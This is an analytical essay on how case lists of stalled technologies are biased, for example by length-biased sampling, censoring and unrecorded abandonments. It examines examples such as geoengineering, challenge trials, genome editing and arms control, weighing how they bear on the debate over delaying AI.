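Accidents are among the most memorable parts of a technology's history. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power often cite the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Opponents of vaccine challenge trials often cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. He suggests that these events may have changed what happened to the technologies, or that people who oppose a technology for any reason may cite a memorable event because it helps their argument. Both could be true, and he doesn't know how much each contributes.

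Dates offer some help, because an accident cannot cause a restriction that came before it. For nuclear power, the three possible starting points AI Impacts gives are the 1964 cancellation of the Bodega Bay plant in California, the 1987 Italian referendum, and Germany's 2011 decision to close its reactors. The Italian vote came a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the German decision came in the year of the Fukushima disaster. The Bodega Bay cancellation came before both disasters and before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

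Accidents therefore probably influenced the timing of some restrictions, but they can't be the whole explanation. France and Italy both learned of Chernobyl in 1986, but nuclear plants remained much more acceptable in France. Korzekwa points out that the disaster was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. Scientists can also agree on a restriction before any accident, as they did with the recombinant DNA moratorium.

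Whichever explanation is right, an accident makes a stall easier to remember, so lists will tend to contain too many stalls that involved accidents. Readers who look for what the entries have in common will then overrate accidents as a cause.

### Why long stalls dominate a snapshot

Someone who compiles cases only from stalls in progress today will over-represent long ones, even with a perfect memory. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. Similarly, long-stay patients make up a larger share of the patients in a hospital on a given day than of all the patients admitted.

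Suppose that stalls begin at a constant rate of *r* a year, that *T* is the length of a stall, and that *p(t)* is the share of stalls that last *t* years. A stall of length *t* is in progress today only if it began within the past *t* years. The expected number of such stalls is therefore *r* × *p(t)* × *t*. Adding up all lengths gives a total of *r* × E[T] stalls in progress, where E[T] is the mean length. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that stalls of length *t* make up *t* × *p(t)* / E[T] of the snapshot, so each stall's chance of being in it is proportional to its length. The mean length in the snapshot is

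E[T²] / E[T],

where E[T²] is the mean of the squared lengths.

For example, suppose one stall begins each year, and 90 per cent of stalls last 2 years while 10 per cent last 40. The mean length is 5.8 years. On any given day, an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 short stalls and 0.1 × 40 = 4 long ones are in progress. Long stalls therefore make up 69 per cent of those in progress, although they are only 10 per cent of all stalls. The mean length of the stalls in progress is (1.8 × 2 + 4 × 40) / 5.8, or about 28 years, compared with 5.8 years for all stalls.

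The snapshot makes stalls seem to last almost five times as long as they do. It also makes them look rarer, because a compiler will find about six stalls when 100 begin every century. The size of the bias depends on how much stalls vary in length, and there would be no bias if they all lasted equally long.

A compiler who looks further back will reduce the bias. Among all stalls in progress at any time in the past 20 years, 23 per cent would be long and the mean length would be about 11 years. But journalists and historians also have more time to write about long stalls, so a search of written sources may still over-represent them.

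AI Impacts dates all three of its investigated cases "to Present", with start dates of 1974 for challenge trials, 1974 or 2006 for geoengineering, and 1964, 1987 or 2011 for nuclear power. Length-biased sampling would produce this pattern, though three cases are too few to establish it. The page's uninvestigated entries also include a delay in nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War, so the full page is not a pure snapshot of ongoing cases.

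The missing short stalls matter to the argument about AI because Grace hopes for a delay of perhaps a couple of years. Cases that have lasted decades can't show how often people achieve a delay that short.

The dates also don't mean that work stopped completely. Korzekwa counts at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. He also reports that publications on geoengineering increased more than twentyfold within two years of 2006, when a prominent climate scientist broke the taboo on the subject.

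### Stalls that have not ended

If a stall began in 1974 and still continues, a researcher knows only its minimum length. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored.

Treating the time so far as the full length underestimates how long an ongoing stall will last. On a random day, a stall in progress is on average halfway through, so the stalls in the example would have lasted about 14 years, compared with a final average of 28. That is still well above the true mean of 5.8 years for all stalls. Underestimating ongoing stalls and over-representing long ones bias the average in opposite directions, but a compiler can't rely on the two errors to cancel out.

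Leaving out unfinished cases makes stalls look shorter than they are. This affects lists of failed restrictions, because people are most likely to call a restriction a failure once it has ended. In the example, 36 short stalls and 4 long ones would have begun in the past 40 years, and none of the long ones would have ended yet. A list of the stalls from that period that had ended would contain only two-year stalls. Most of the failed restrictions that Barnett and colleagues cite, such as Britain's ban on exporting machinery, have ended.

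Researchers can correct for both problems. They should first select stalls by start date, for instance by including every stall that began between 1960 and 1990, however long it lasted. This avoids the over-representation of long stalls in a snapshot. They can then estimate a survival curve, which gives the share of stalls that last beyond each length of time.

Suppose researchers find ten stalls in this way, but over a period that runs up to the present. Four ended after 2 years and one after 10. The other five are still going, and they began 3, 3, 20, 30 and 40 years ago. If the researchers ignore the five unfinished stalls, they will conclude that no stall lasts longer than 10 years. If they treat the unfinished stalls as ending today, they will conclude that 30 per cent last longer than that.

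A survival curve uses each stall for as long as the researchers could observe it. Six of the ten stalls lasted beyond two years, which is 60 per cent. Two of those six are too recent to have been observed for ten years. Three of the other four lasted beyond the tenth year, which is 75 per cent. Multiplying the two percentages gives an estimate that 45 per cent of stalls last beyond ten years. This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that the two recent stalls will turn out much like the older ones. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, governments had become quicker to lift restrictions.

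A survival curve can't correct for short stalls that are missing from the list, so the choice of cases matters most. Choosing by start date is difficult because few people record a stall when it begins. Researchers could start with events that have recorded dates, such as every moratorium that scientists proposed in the 1970s or every ban that a legislature debated. The recombinant DNA pause would then count as one case of about seven months, alongside proposals from the same years that few people now remember.

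## Quietly abandoned technologies that no list records

People abandon many technologies quietly, without a public decision, a ban or a lasting record. A budget runs out, an engineer changes jobs, or a company stops mentioning a product. Historians can recover a forgotten proposal only if somebody wrote it down, so case lists probably miss most of these endings. How much this matters for the debate about AI depends on how many of them were acts of restraint.

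### Maas's argument that restraint is undercounted

Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that the history of technology makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the dangerous weapons that appeared and the arms control agreements that failed, while weapons that nobody built end up in footnotes or are forgotten. Maas adds that some cases are also hard to discover, because the people who considered the technology may have kept no clear records, or because the technology may be so absent from life today that nobody suspects anyone ever took it seriously.

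He also thinks that people misread the cases they do know about. When a state gives up an important technology because of its risks, observers may assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could. For example, the physicist Edward Teller planned nuclear weapons of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but they were never built. Someone who assumes that such a bomb was useless or impossible will not count its abandonment as restraint.

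A lack of records is weak evidence for this argument, because there would also be no records if nobody had ever considered the technology. Motives can also be misread in the other direction, since an official whose project is failing may prefer to say that he stopped it for safety reasons. Historians still disagree about why drivers gave up early electric cars.

Maas describes many motives besides doubts about cost and feasibility. Some actors thought a technology redundant, and others stopped because of political instability, quarrels between institutions or diplomatic haggling. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases". One of his examples is the Strategic Computing Initiative, an early AI programme with which the US military research agency DARPA hoped to develop thinking machines. DARPA ended it in the early 1990s and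 moved the money to applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Nothing in his description suggests that DARPA was being cautious about AI.

### What the missing cases would change

Suppose historians know of 1,000 comparable technologies. Forty of them stalled, 20 because of restraint. They then search the archives and find another 200 that people quietly abandoned, 10 of them because of restraint.

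| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Stalls | 40 (4%) | 240 (20%) |
| Cases of restraint | 20 (2%) | 30 (2.5%) |
| Share of stalls due to restraint | 50% | 12.5% |

The search makes stalls look five times as common, but it hardly changes the rate of restraint, because each newly found case also adds to the total number of technologies. In this example, restraint explains 2 per cent of the technologies historians already knew about, so the rate rises only if restraint explains a larger share of the new cases. If it explained 2 of the 200 new cases, the rate would fall to about 1.8 per cent. If it explained 100 of them, the rate would rise to 10 per cent.

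Maas is therefore almost certainly right that lists omit many abandoned technologies. Whether the lists also make restraint look too rare depends on why people abandoned the missing technologies. To find out, researchers need a field where someone recorded projects when they began, before anyone knew how they would end.

### Drug projects that ended without an announcement

Drug development is such a field. Companies must take each drug through standard stages, and commercial databases track it from early research to sale or abandonment. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) used one of these databases to study 16,015 projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010.

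Even in this database, most endings went unreported. Companies or other sources reported a termination for only 14 per cent of the projects, although earlier research implied that firms discontinue more than 80 per cent of drugs. If both figures applied to the same projects, only about one ending in six would have been reported. The database also contained 19,697 projects, 55 per cent of all those from the same years, with no recorded development activity after they began. Cunningham and colleagues left these out of their main analysis.

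"Killer Acquisitions" examines whether companies buy rivals to shut down competing drugs, a practice it calls a killer acquisition. Its main example is Questcor, which had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for rare conditions such as infantile spasms. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, but did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, later accused Questcor of thwarting a challenge to its monopoly.

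Cunningham and colleagues looked for a wider pattern by comparing acquired drugs that overlapped with one of the buyer's own products or projects to those that did not. Two drugs overlapped if they treated the same disease by the same biological mechanism. Companies reported few terminations, so the researchers checked, for each year, whether a project showed any sign of development. After acquisition, drugs without an overlap had a 17.5 per cent chance of showing such a sign in a given year. For drugs with an overlap, the chance was 13.4 per cent, or 23.4 per cent lower.

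They then estimated how many killer acquisitions would produce this difference. Suppose that a share *n* of the overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions, with no chance of further development, and that the rest continued at the normal rate. Then

13.4 = (1 − *n*) × 17.5,

so *n* is about 23.4 per cent. Overlapping drugs made up 22.7 per cent of acquired projects, and 23.4 per cent of 22.7 per cent is 5.3 per cent. A second version, which uses drugs that nobody acquired as the normal rate, gives 7.4 per cent. This corresponds to about 46 to 63 acquisitions a year, or roughly 1.5 per cent of all drug projects.

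A buyer with a similar drug might discontinue a project because it recognises sooner that the project is weak. The consultancy Economists Incorporated raised this objection in *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry* and called the evidence suggestive but not definitive. Cunningham and colleagues partly answer it with their finding that purchases of overlapping drugs clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify the FTC, while other purchases did not. Better judgement about weak drugs would not explain that clustering. Companies had discontinued 95 per cent of the drugs bought for slightly less than the notification price and launched 2 per cent, compared with 83 and 9 per cent of those bought for slightly more.

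Killer acquisitions support one part of Maas's argument, because a drug that might have worked disappears and outsiders assume that it failed. But the hidden motive is profit, not restraint. Questcor appeared to have an incentive to develop Synacthen, but it earned more by not developing it. Someone compiling cases who knew only that the company held the rights to a promising drug and did nothing with it could easily mistake this for restraint.

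*Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), a study ordered by the European Commission, looked more closely at individual cases. It collected 6,315 pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research agreements as well as takeovers. It established what 3,193 of the deals covered and found 240 that brought together drug projects likely to compete. In 89 of these (37 per cent), one of the projects was later discontinued, and public records showed no clear technical or safety reason.

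*Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that 183 of the 240 pharmaceutical deals involved or led to some discontinuation. About half of them had no clear explanation in the records, even though drug trials are among the best-documented projects in any industry. Where a trial register did not record an ending, Buccirossi and colleagues inferred one from at least two years of inactivity with no later development. They concluded that public information is usually not enough to establish a company's motive, and that investigators would need its internal documents.

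Neither study counted the drugs that companies gave up out of concern for other people, so neither can show how rare such decisions are. A safety reason in a trial register isn't a sign of restraint, because regulators would be unlikely to approve a drug that injured volunteers, and the company usually gives up very little by dropping it. The drug data are good evidence that quiet abandonment is common, but weak evidence that much of it is restraint.

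### Studies that scientists dropped after a political controversy

In July 2003, Republican congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. A few months later, a congressional employee mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended all the grants, and no one lost funding.

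For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the scientists in 2005 and 2006, then surveyed all 162 whose grants had come under attack. Of the 82 who replied, 51 per cent said they had removed "red flag" words, such as "gay" or "needle-exchange", from the titles and summaries of later applications. Seventeen per cent had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and another 7 per cent had redesigned studies to make them less controversial. Four had changed careers or moved to more secure jobs, including one who left the country and one who gave up academic research.

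One interviewee had proposed a study of men who have sex with men. Reviewers had commented on the proposal and it only needed revision, but the team "kind of sat on that" and turned to other work. Nobody banned the study or announced its end, so someone compiling a list of stalled research would be very unlikely to find it.

This is closer to restraint than the drug cases, because the scientists gave up work they believed in and thought they could do. But they feared losing money, not doing harm. AI Impacts would exclude them for the same reason it excludes a company that fears lawsuits. They were responding to an informal restriction that Congress never enacted. The studies also concerned human behaviour, so the survey shows how researchers react to political pressure but not how often anyone gives up a technology.

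Kempner warned that her study could not prove that the controversy caused these decisions. She relied on the scientists' memories of events two to three years earlier. Half of them did not reply, and three declined to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data. Others were eager to speak out, so the true share that dropped studies could be higher or lower than 17 per cent. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024) combined publication data with 12 interviews. After the NIH investigated scientists' links with China, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences. Most interviewees were reluctant to start or continue joint projects.

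Besides hiding real stalls, poor records can add false ones to a list, as can happen when scientists disguise their grant applications. About three times as many scientists in the survey changed their wording as dropped a study. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Someone who searched the NIH database for the old terms would find fewer grants and might conclude that the field had stalled, even though much of the work had continued under other names. For this reason, Kempner could not use keyword searches to check whether funding had fallen.

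### The American rule on strep A vaccines

Few people outside medicine have heard of the ban on strep A vaccine trials, which Grace cited as an example and attributed to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Strep A causes sore throats and skin infections, and can lead to rheumatic fever, which damages the heart. Grace noted that the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

According to the FDA, the rule it issued in January 1979 did not ban trials. The rule followed an expert panel's review of older bacterial products that were already on sale. Many were mixtures of killed bacteria that manufacturers recommended for colds, asthma or arthritis. They carried the label "No U.S. Standard of Potency" because nobody had defined how strong they should be, and the manufacturers had no controlled evidence that the products were safe or effective.

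The panel had specific reasons to worry about strep A in these mixtures. Early attempts at vaccination had caused severe reactions. In a 1969 study, three children whose siblings had rheumatic fever developed the disease themselves after receiving a partly purified vaccine. Laboratory work also suggested that an immune response to the bacterium could attack heart muscle. The panel called the uncontrolled use of strep A in these products an unacceptable risk. But it expressly did not condemn purified vaccines, and it referred to controlled human studies then under way.

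The FDA set out this history when it abolished the rule in *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005). It concluded that the rule had only ever applied to the old, poorly defined products, none of which was still on the market. A later FDA notice confirmed that the rule ended on 2 June 2006.

The FDA wrote this account 26 years later, and an agency has reasons to play down the harm done by its rules. But the panel's remarks about purified vaccines, which date from 1977, before the rule took effect, support the FDA's account.

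The rule may still have held vaccines back. The FDA acknowledged that people had read it as covering new vaccines too, and that developers had complained about it at public meetings, including a workshop in March 2004. The case resembles that of the English investors who wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed mechanised sawmills. It is unclear how much the rule delayed a vaccine. The FDA gave no example of a project abandoned because of it, and the three cases of rheumatic fever could have discouraged developers on their own.

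The example supports Maas on undercounting, because an obscure regulation apparently discouraged work that it did not forbid, and hardly any historian of technology would have noticed. But the case entered the debate wrongly described as a 30-year ban on human trials, and it can't be used to show what happens when a government forbids testing. Such mistakes are more likely with forgotten cases than with famous ones, because compilers will often have to rely on a single short description.

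### Lists written before anyone knew the outcome

One way to find forgotten technologies is to start with old predictions. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. They could not have selected the innovations by outcome, so the list contains successes, failures and technologies that almost nobody remembers. It includes pocket telephones, but also human hibernation for medical purposes, artificial moons to light large areas at night, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

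In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright graded a set of past forecasts. Fewer than half of the predicted innovations had arrived by 2000, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication had.

Not every failed prediction is a stalled technology, let alone a case of restraint. Nobody has worked out how to make people hibernate safely, so Kahn and Wiener were probably too optimistic about it. Nuclear excavation is a better candidate. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested it and then gave it up, amid worries about fallout and doubts about its usefulness. A researcher would have to investigate each missing innovation and decide why it didn't arrive.

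Suppose this research checked 100 innovations that experts had predicted and found 55 missing. Of those, 40 were unworkable or too expensive, 10 had lost out to something better, and 5 had stopped because people were worried about harm. The rate of restraint would then be 5 per cent of the predicted innovations. With a sample of only 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, but this would still be a real estimate of a base rate.

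Old forecasts also have gaps. Kahn and Wiener could list only what people were already discussing in 1967, so they would have missed secret projects and ideas that a company had considered and dropped in private. They also chose innovations they thought very likely. If they expected governments to forbid something, they would have left it out, and the rate of restraint in their list would be too low. The large difference between computing and other fields also means that an average across all 100 predictions may not describe any particular technology well.

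Researchers could avoid some of these problems by using records that organisations made for other purposes, such as patent applications or lists of newly funded projects. The drug database is useful for the same reason. It includes projects that were never likely to succeed and that no futurist would have mentioned.

### Estimating how many cases are missing

Another method uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Ecologists, who developed it to count animals, call it capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

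For technologies, let *N* be the unknown number of stalls, *n₁* the number on the first list, *n₂* the number on the second, and *m* the number on both. If the second compiler was no more likely to find the cases on the first list than any others, then the share of the first list that he found should be about the same as the share of all stalls that he found:

*m* / *n₁* ≈ *n₂* / *N*, and so *N* ≈ *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*.

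Suppose one list has 20 cases, another has 160, and 16 are on both. The longer list contains 80 per cent of the cases on the shorter one, so its 160 cases should be about 80 per cent of all stalls. The estimated total is 20 × 160 / 16 = 200. The two lists contain 164 different cases between them, which leaves about 36 that neither compiler found.

Because the first list is so short, chance can change the estimate considerably. An overlap of 13 would give an estimate of 246, and an overlap of 19 would give 168. Two larger problems both make the estimate too low.

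Compilers often use the same sources. Suppose the short list's compiler took 12 of his 20 cases from the long one. Those 12 were bound to be on both lists, so only the 8 he found himself can be used to estimate how complete the long list is. If 4 of those 8 are also on the long list, then it contains about half of all stalls, and the estimated total rises from 200 to 8 × 160 / 4 = 320. The real lists have this problem too. Grace drew on Maas's spreadsheet, so whatever she took from it has to be removed from her list before the formula can be applied.

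Some stalls are also much easier to find than others. If there were 1,000 stalls and 800 left no record, two compilers working independently could draw only on the other 200. If one found 20 and the other 160, they would have about 16 in common, and the formula would again give 200. That would be the correct number of recorded stalls, but it would leave out the 800 unrecorded ones, which concern Maas most. The estimate would also be too low if obscure cases had a small chance of being listed instead of none, because both compilers would still tend to find the same prominent ones.

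Errors in matching the lists can raise the estimate instead. If one compiler writes "genetics" and another lists gene drives and modified food separately, a reader may miss the overlap, which lowers *m* and raises *N*. The same happens if the compilers have different inclusion rules. Maas accepts any long delay, while Grace requires concern about safety or ethics, so many of his cases could not have appeared on her list.

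The method would work better with lists from very different sources, such as newspapers and the internal archives of research agencies. With three or more lists, statisticians can also estimate how much the lists depend on each other and partly correct for it. They still can't count technologies that had no chance of appearing on any list. The method also doesn't reveal motives, so researchers who estimated that 36 stalls were missing would not know whether any of them resulted from restraint.

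## Technologies worth little to those who gave them up

Giving up a technology is restraint only if whoever decided had an apparent incentive to go ahead. Private value, the gain the decision-maker could keep, is a better measure of that incentive than social value, the gain to everyone. Case lists often use social value, but most of that gain may go to people who had no say in the decision.

Suppose a technology would cost $10 billion to build and bring the world $1 trillion in benefits. An actor would have to keep 1 per cent of the benefits to break even. One that could keep only 0.5 per cent would lose $5 billion, so it would have good reason not to build the technology, even though the world would forgo a net gain of $990 billion.

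Counting such cases as restraint overstates how often restraint occurs. Suppose that 20 of 100 technologies of great social value stalled after people raised concerns about harm. If the actors in 12 of those 20 cases would have lost money by continuing, only the other 8 can be cases of restraint. The 12 must also be removed from the total, because nobody had an incentive to pursue them. The rate then falls from 20 per cent to 8 in 88, or about 9 per cent.

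A reader can test an entry by asking who decided, what that actor could have kept, and what the actor believed at the time. Private value includes more than money, since a general may want a stronger army and a health minister may want credit for saving lives. As Korzekwa points out, governments subsidise solar panels and obesity research, so gains to the public give them some incentive.

He still thinks the test is a serious problem for AI Impacts' three investigated cases. The technologies' value to society is hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but he can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He calls this uncertainty "the biggest reason for doubt that these cases demonstrate strong resistance to technological temptation".

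### Geoengineering

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger's case study of geoengineering, estimates that spraying reflective particles would have a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year and, by mid-century, worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year. The incentives look much weaker in Heninger's estimates of what particular actors could gain.

| Actor | Possible gain | What weakens the incentive |
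|---|---|---|
| Many countries together | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Agreement is difficult, and side effects might cost up to about $100 billion a year |
| One large country | About $10 billion a year, after costs | The risks are poorly understood |
| A coastal city | Avoided flood damage | Levees and dikes cost about the same or less |
| A large oil company | Protection of its market | The net benefit looks marginal, and a backlash might cost it important markets |

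The benefits are 100 to 10,000 times the direct cost for the world, but only about 2 to 11 times for a large country. That is still a good return, and the estimate for a country may be too low, because Heninger based it on what countries spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. A country that suffered a quarter of the world's climate damage would avoid $250 billion of damage a year even at the lowest global figure.

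But most of these benefits are decades away. The particles would work within months or years, so a government can wait until warming does more damage. Korzekwa is therefore not surprised that nobody has used the technology yet. He finds the lack of research harder to explain, because research is cheap and would give governments the option to act later.

Climate scientists, funding agencies and environmental groups made most of the decisions about research, and none of them stood to receive trillions of dollars. Scientists could gain publications, and they published far more after the taboo on the subject broke in 2006. The taboo had apparently kept some of them from work they were willing to do. This is the best evidence of restraint in this case, but the stakes were academic careers rather than the climate benefits in AI Impacts' table.

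A technology's expected value to a government also depends on what that government believes about the risks. AI Impacts considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but also says that large countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to be sure. Suppose a government expects to gain $10 billion in a year if all goes well, but sees a 5 per cent chance of a failure that would cost it $300 billion. Its expected result is a loss of $5.5 billion. It would be acting in its own interest by waiting, even if its beliefs were wrong.

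### Companies that expect to profit from cooling the Earth

Until recently, governments and philanthropies paid for most solar geoengineering research, according to the German broadcaster DW. Private investors have since entered the field. The largest venture is Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company that three physicists founded in 2023. Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* reported in October 2025 that the company was seeking patents and had promised to deploy its particles only under the direction of governments, which it hopes will be its customers.

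Stardust had raised $75 million by May 2026. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) describes a 2023 presentation in which the company told investors to expect revenue of about $1.5 billion a year from full global use, possibly as soon as 2035. The company says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking. That revenue is only 0.015 to 0.15 per cent of the $1–10 trillion in benefits that AI Impacts estimated, but investors were still interested.

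The patents help explain why. Scientists have mostly studied sulphate particles, which are cheap and easy for anyone to make, so a company could hardly charge much for them. Stardust's particles are made of silica, and one version has a calcium carbonate core. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, told Heatmap News that sulphates are almost certainly the better choice because scientists have studied them for decades. If he is right, Stardust's particles are worth more to the company than sulphates but less to society.

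No one is cooling the planet yet. Stardust estimates that cooling it by about half a degree would cost $10 billion a year, according to Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026). E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* reported that Stardust planned contained outdoor experiments as early as April 2026, but *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global*, in the Argentine newspaper La Capital, says the company has so far done only laboratory tests. Make Sunsets, a much smaller American company, claims to have released sulphates and has sold "cooling credits" to fund the releases. Mexico responded by banning solar geoengineering experiments.

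Politicians may also see more to gain from solar geoengineering than they used to. In *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, Hiar (2026) quotes a former United Nations official as saying that American and European policymakers are considering it in private. In *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*, Hiar (2026) reports that a former adviser to Donald Trump suggested it could give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage.

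Low private value would explain why geoengineering saw little activity for so long and grew once somebody found a way to charge for it. But over the same years, temperatures rose and efforts to cut emissions faltered, so we can't separate these causes by timing alone. Anyone who lists geoengineering as a stalled technology today should record that deployment has stalled while research and investment have grown.

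### Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines

In a case study, AI Impacts (2023) estimated that challenge trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available two months sooner, because a challenge trial takes about two months and the ordinary final-stage trials took four. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $10–22 trillion over 25 months, or $0.8–1.8 trillion for every two months. AI Impacts multiplied this by four for a world total of roughly $3–7 trillion.

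The estimate assumes that researchers could have finished all preparations by July 2020. But according to the same case study, preparations usually take 12 to 18 months, and at least eight. Scientists identified the virus in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, about when the ordinary trials produced their results. Even the social value therefore depends on preparing faster than AI Impacts' minimum. Heninger also considers exposing volunteers directly to infected patients, which might have saved six months, but he calls this estimate very speculative.

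The private value is even less certain. AI Impacts thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions more by launching two months earlier. Korzekwa doubts they could have captured the value, because demand was not changing that quickly. An earlier launch might only have brought sales forward. At 5 per cent interest, receiving $10 billion in profit two months early is worth about $83 million. Taking customers from a slower rival could be worth far more, but the US government had already ordered hundreds of millions of doses from several manufacturers. Even an extra $5 billion would be only about 0.1 per cent of the worldwide saving.

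The companies did not have the final say anyway, because institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether medical research is ethical, can stop a trial. Their members share little of the prestige if a trial succeeds, but they risk disgrace if they approve one that people later condemn. A board that refuses a trial is protecting itself and gives up almost nothing, so by AI Impacts' own rule, the boards were not resisting a temptation.

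The case of challenge trials is better described as a restriction on companies that may have wanted to use them. It is also unclear how strong the restriction is, since AI Impacts gives no example of a board refusing a COVID-19 challenge trial that Pfizer or Moderna had requested. Boards have approved dozens of challenge trials for other diseases.

### Human cloning and genome editing

Grace describes human cloning and genetic modification as economically valuable and thinks they would make countries more competitive. It is hard to see which government would have paid for this, because the costs would be immediate and cloned or edited children would not start work for about 20 years. At 5 per cent interest, a gain of $1 million in 30 years is worth about $230,000 today, and much of it would go to the children rather than the government.

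Parents were more likely customers. But Scottish scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996, so a clinic offering human clones should have expected many miscarriages and sick babies. Companies now clone pets, for about $50,000 a dog, which suggests that some parents would have paid for a cloned child. It also suggests that human cloning would have been a small luxury market and would not have transformed an economy.

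Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. No practical method existed before scientists developed CRISPR in 2012, so a list of stalled technologies should not count earlier decades as restraint. Even now, most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can use in vitro fertilisation and choose an embryo without the disease. Editing would mainly help the few who can't produce a healthy embryo.

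Safety problems reduced the private value further. Hurt (2026), in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, notes geneticist Dieter Egli's 2020 finding that CRISPR can make embryos lose whole chromosomes. In June 2026, Egli reported that a more precise technique had caused no chromosomal changes that his team could detect, but the team still considers medical use premature. Ellen Wright Clayton, a physician and lawyer, expects that only wealthy people could afford such treatments.

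Some entrepreneurs are nevertheless preparing for a market. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and mentions another, Preventive, in San Francisco. US law forbids using edited embryos to make babies. He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done this in China, and he spent three years in prison. So at least one person wanted to go ahead as soon as the method existed, and the law probably holds others back today. Genome editing is therefore a plausible case of restriction, but only since the 2010s and for a market that may be small.

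### Weapons that armies could do without

In her entry on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, Grace adds the caveat "or maybe these just aren't useful". The legal scholar Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, listed effectiveness among the features that have made weapons easier or harder to regulate. States tend to resist rules on weapons that give them a large advantage. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, weighed a weapon's military value against how horrible people consider it. They thought the success of arms control also depended on practical matters, such as whether states could detect cheating.

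Chemical weapons fit this account fairly well. *What does it take to ban a thing*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, attributes the ban partly to gas masks, which protect soldiers, and to wind, which can blow the gas back. But a weapon's usefulness depends on the enemy. Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, when many Iranian soldiers were poorly protected.

States have also limited weapons that were plainly useful. In 1922 the five main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, then the strongest warships. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences against ballistic missiles. In 1987 they agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed almost 2,700. The three treaties lasted about 14, 30 and 31 years.

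These cases refute the idea that states give up only useless weapons, but each government received something in return. Suppose that a new missile costs $10 billion and gives no advantage if both sides have it. If they agree not to build it, each saves $10 billion. Keeping the agreement requires some restraint, because each might still prefer to be the only one with the missile, but both are better off than if both had built it. An actor that stops alone makes a larger sacrifice.

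The value of a weapon can also change after a state has given it up. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, though the United States, Russia and China have not. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. A list compiled in 2015 could have included all five as cases of lasting restraint. Their later withdrawals suggest that this restraint had depended on the mines seeming unnecessary.

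### The 150-year claim and CFCs

Some sceptics claim that in the past 150 years, nobody has effectively banned a technology that was very powerful, immediately useful, and profitable or valuable to an army. One sceptic offered to bet up to $1,000 that no one could find a counterexample. An opponent named CFCs and human cloning, but thought the bet was too vague to settle.

Cloning is a poor counterexample because it was neither powerful nor clearly profitable. The 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding, although many countries have their own bans. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, replies more broadly that private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, and that the United States regulates industries from medicine to nail care. These examples suggest that governments can restrict profitable businesses. But companies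 still sell medicines, so most of the examples are not bans, which is what the sceptics asked for.

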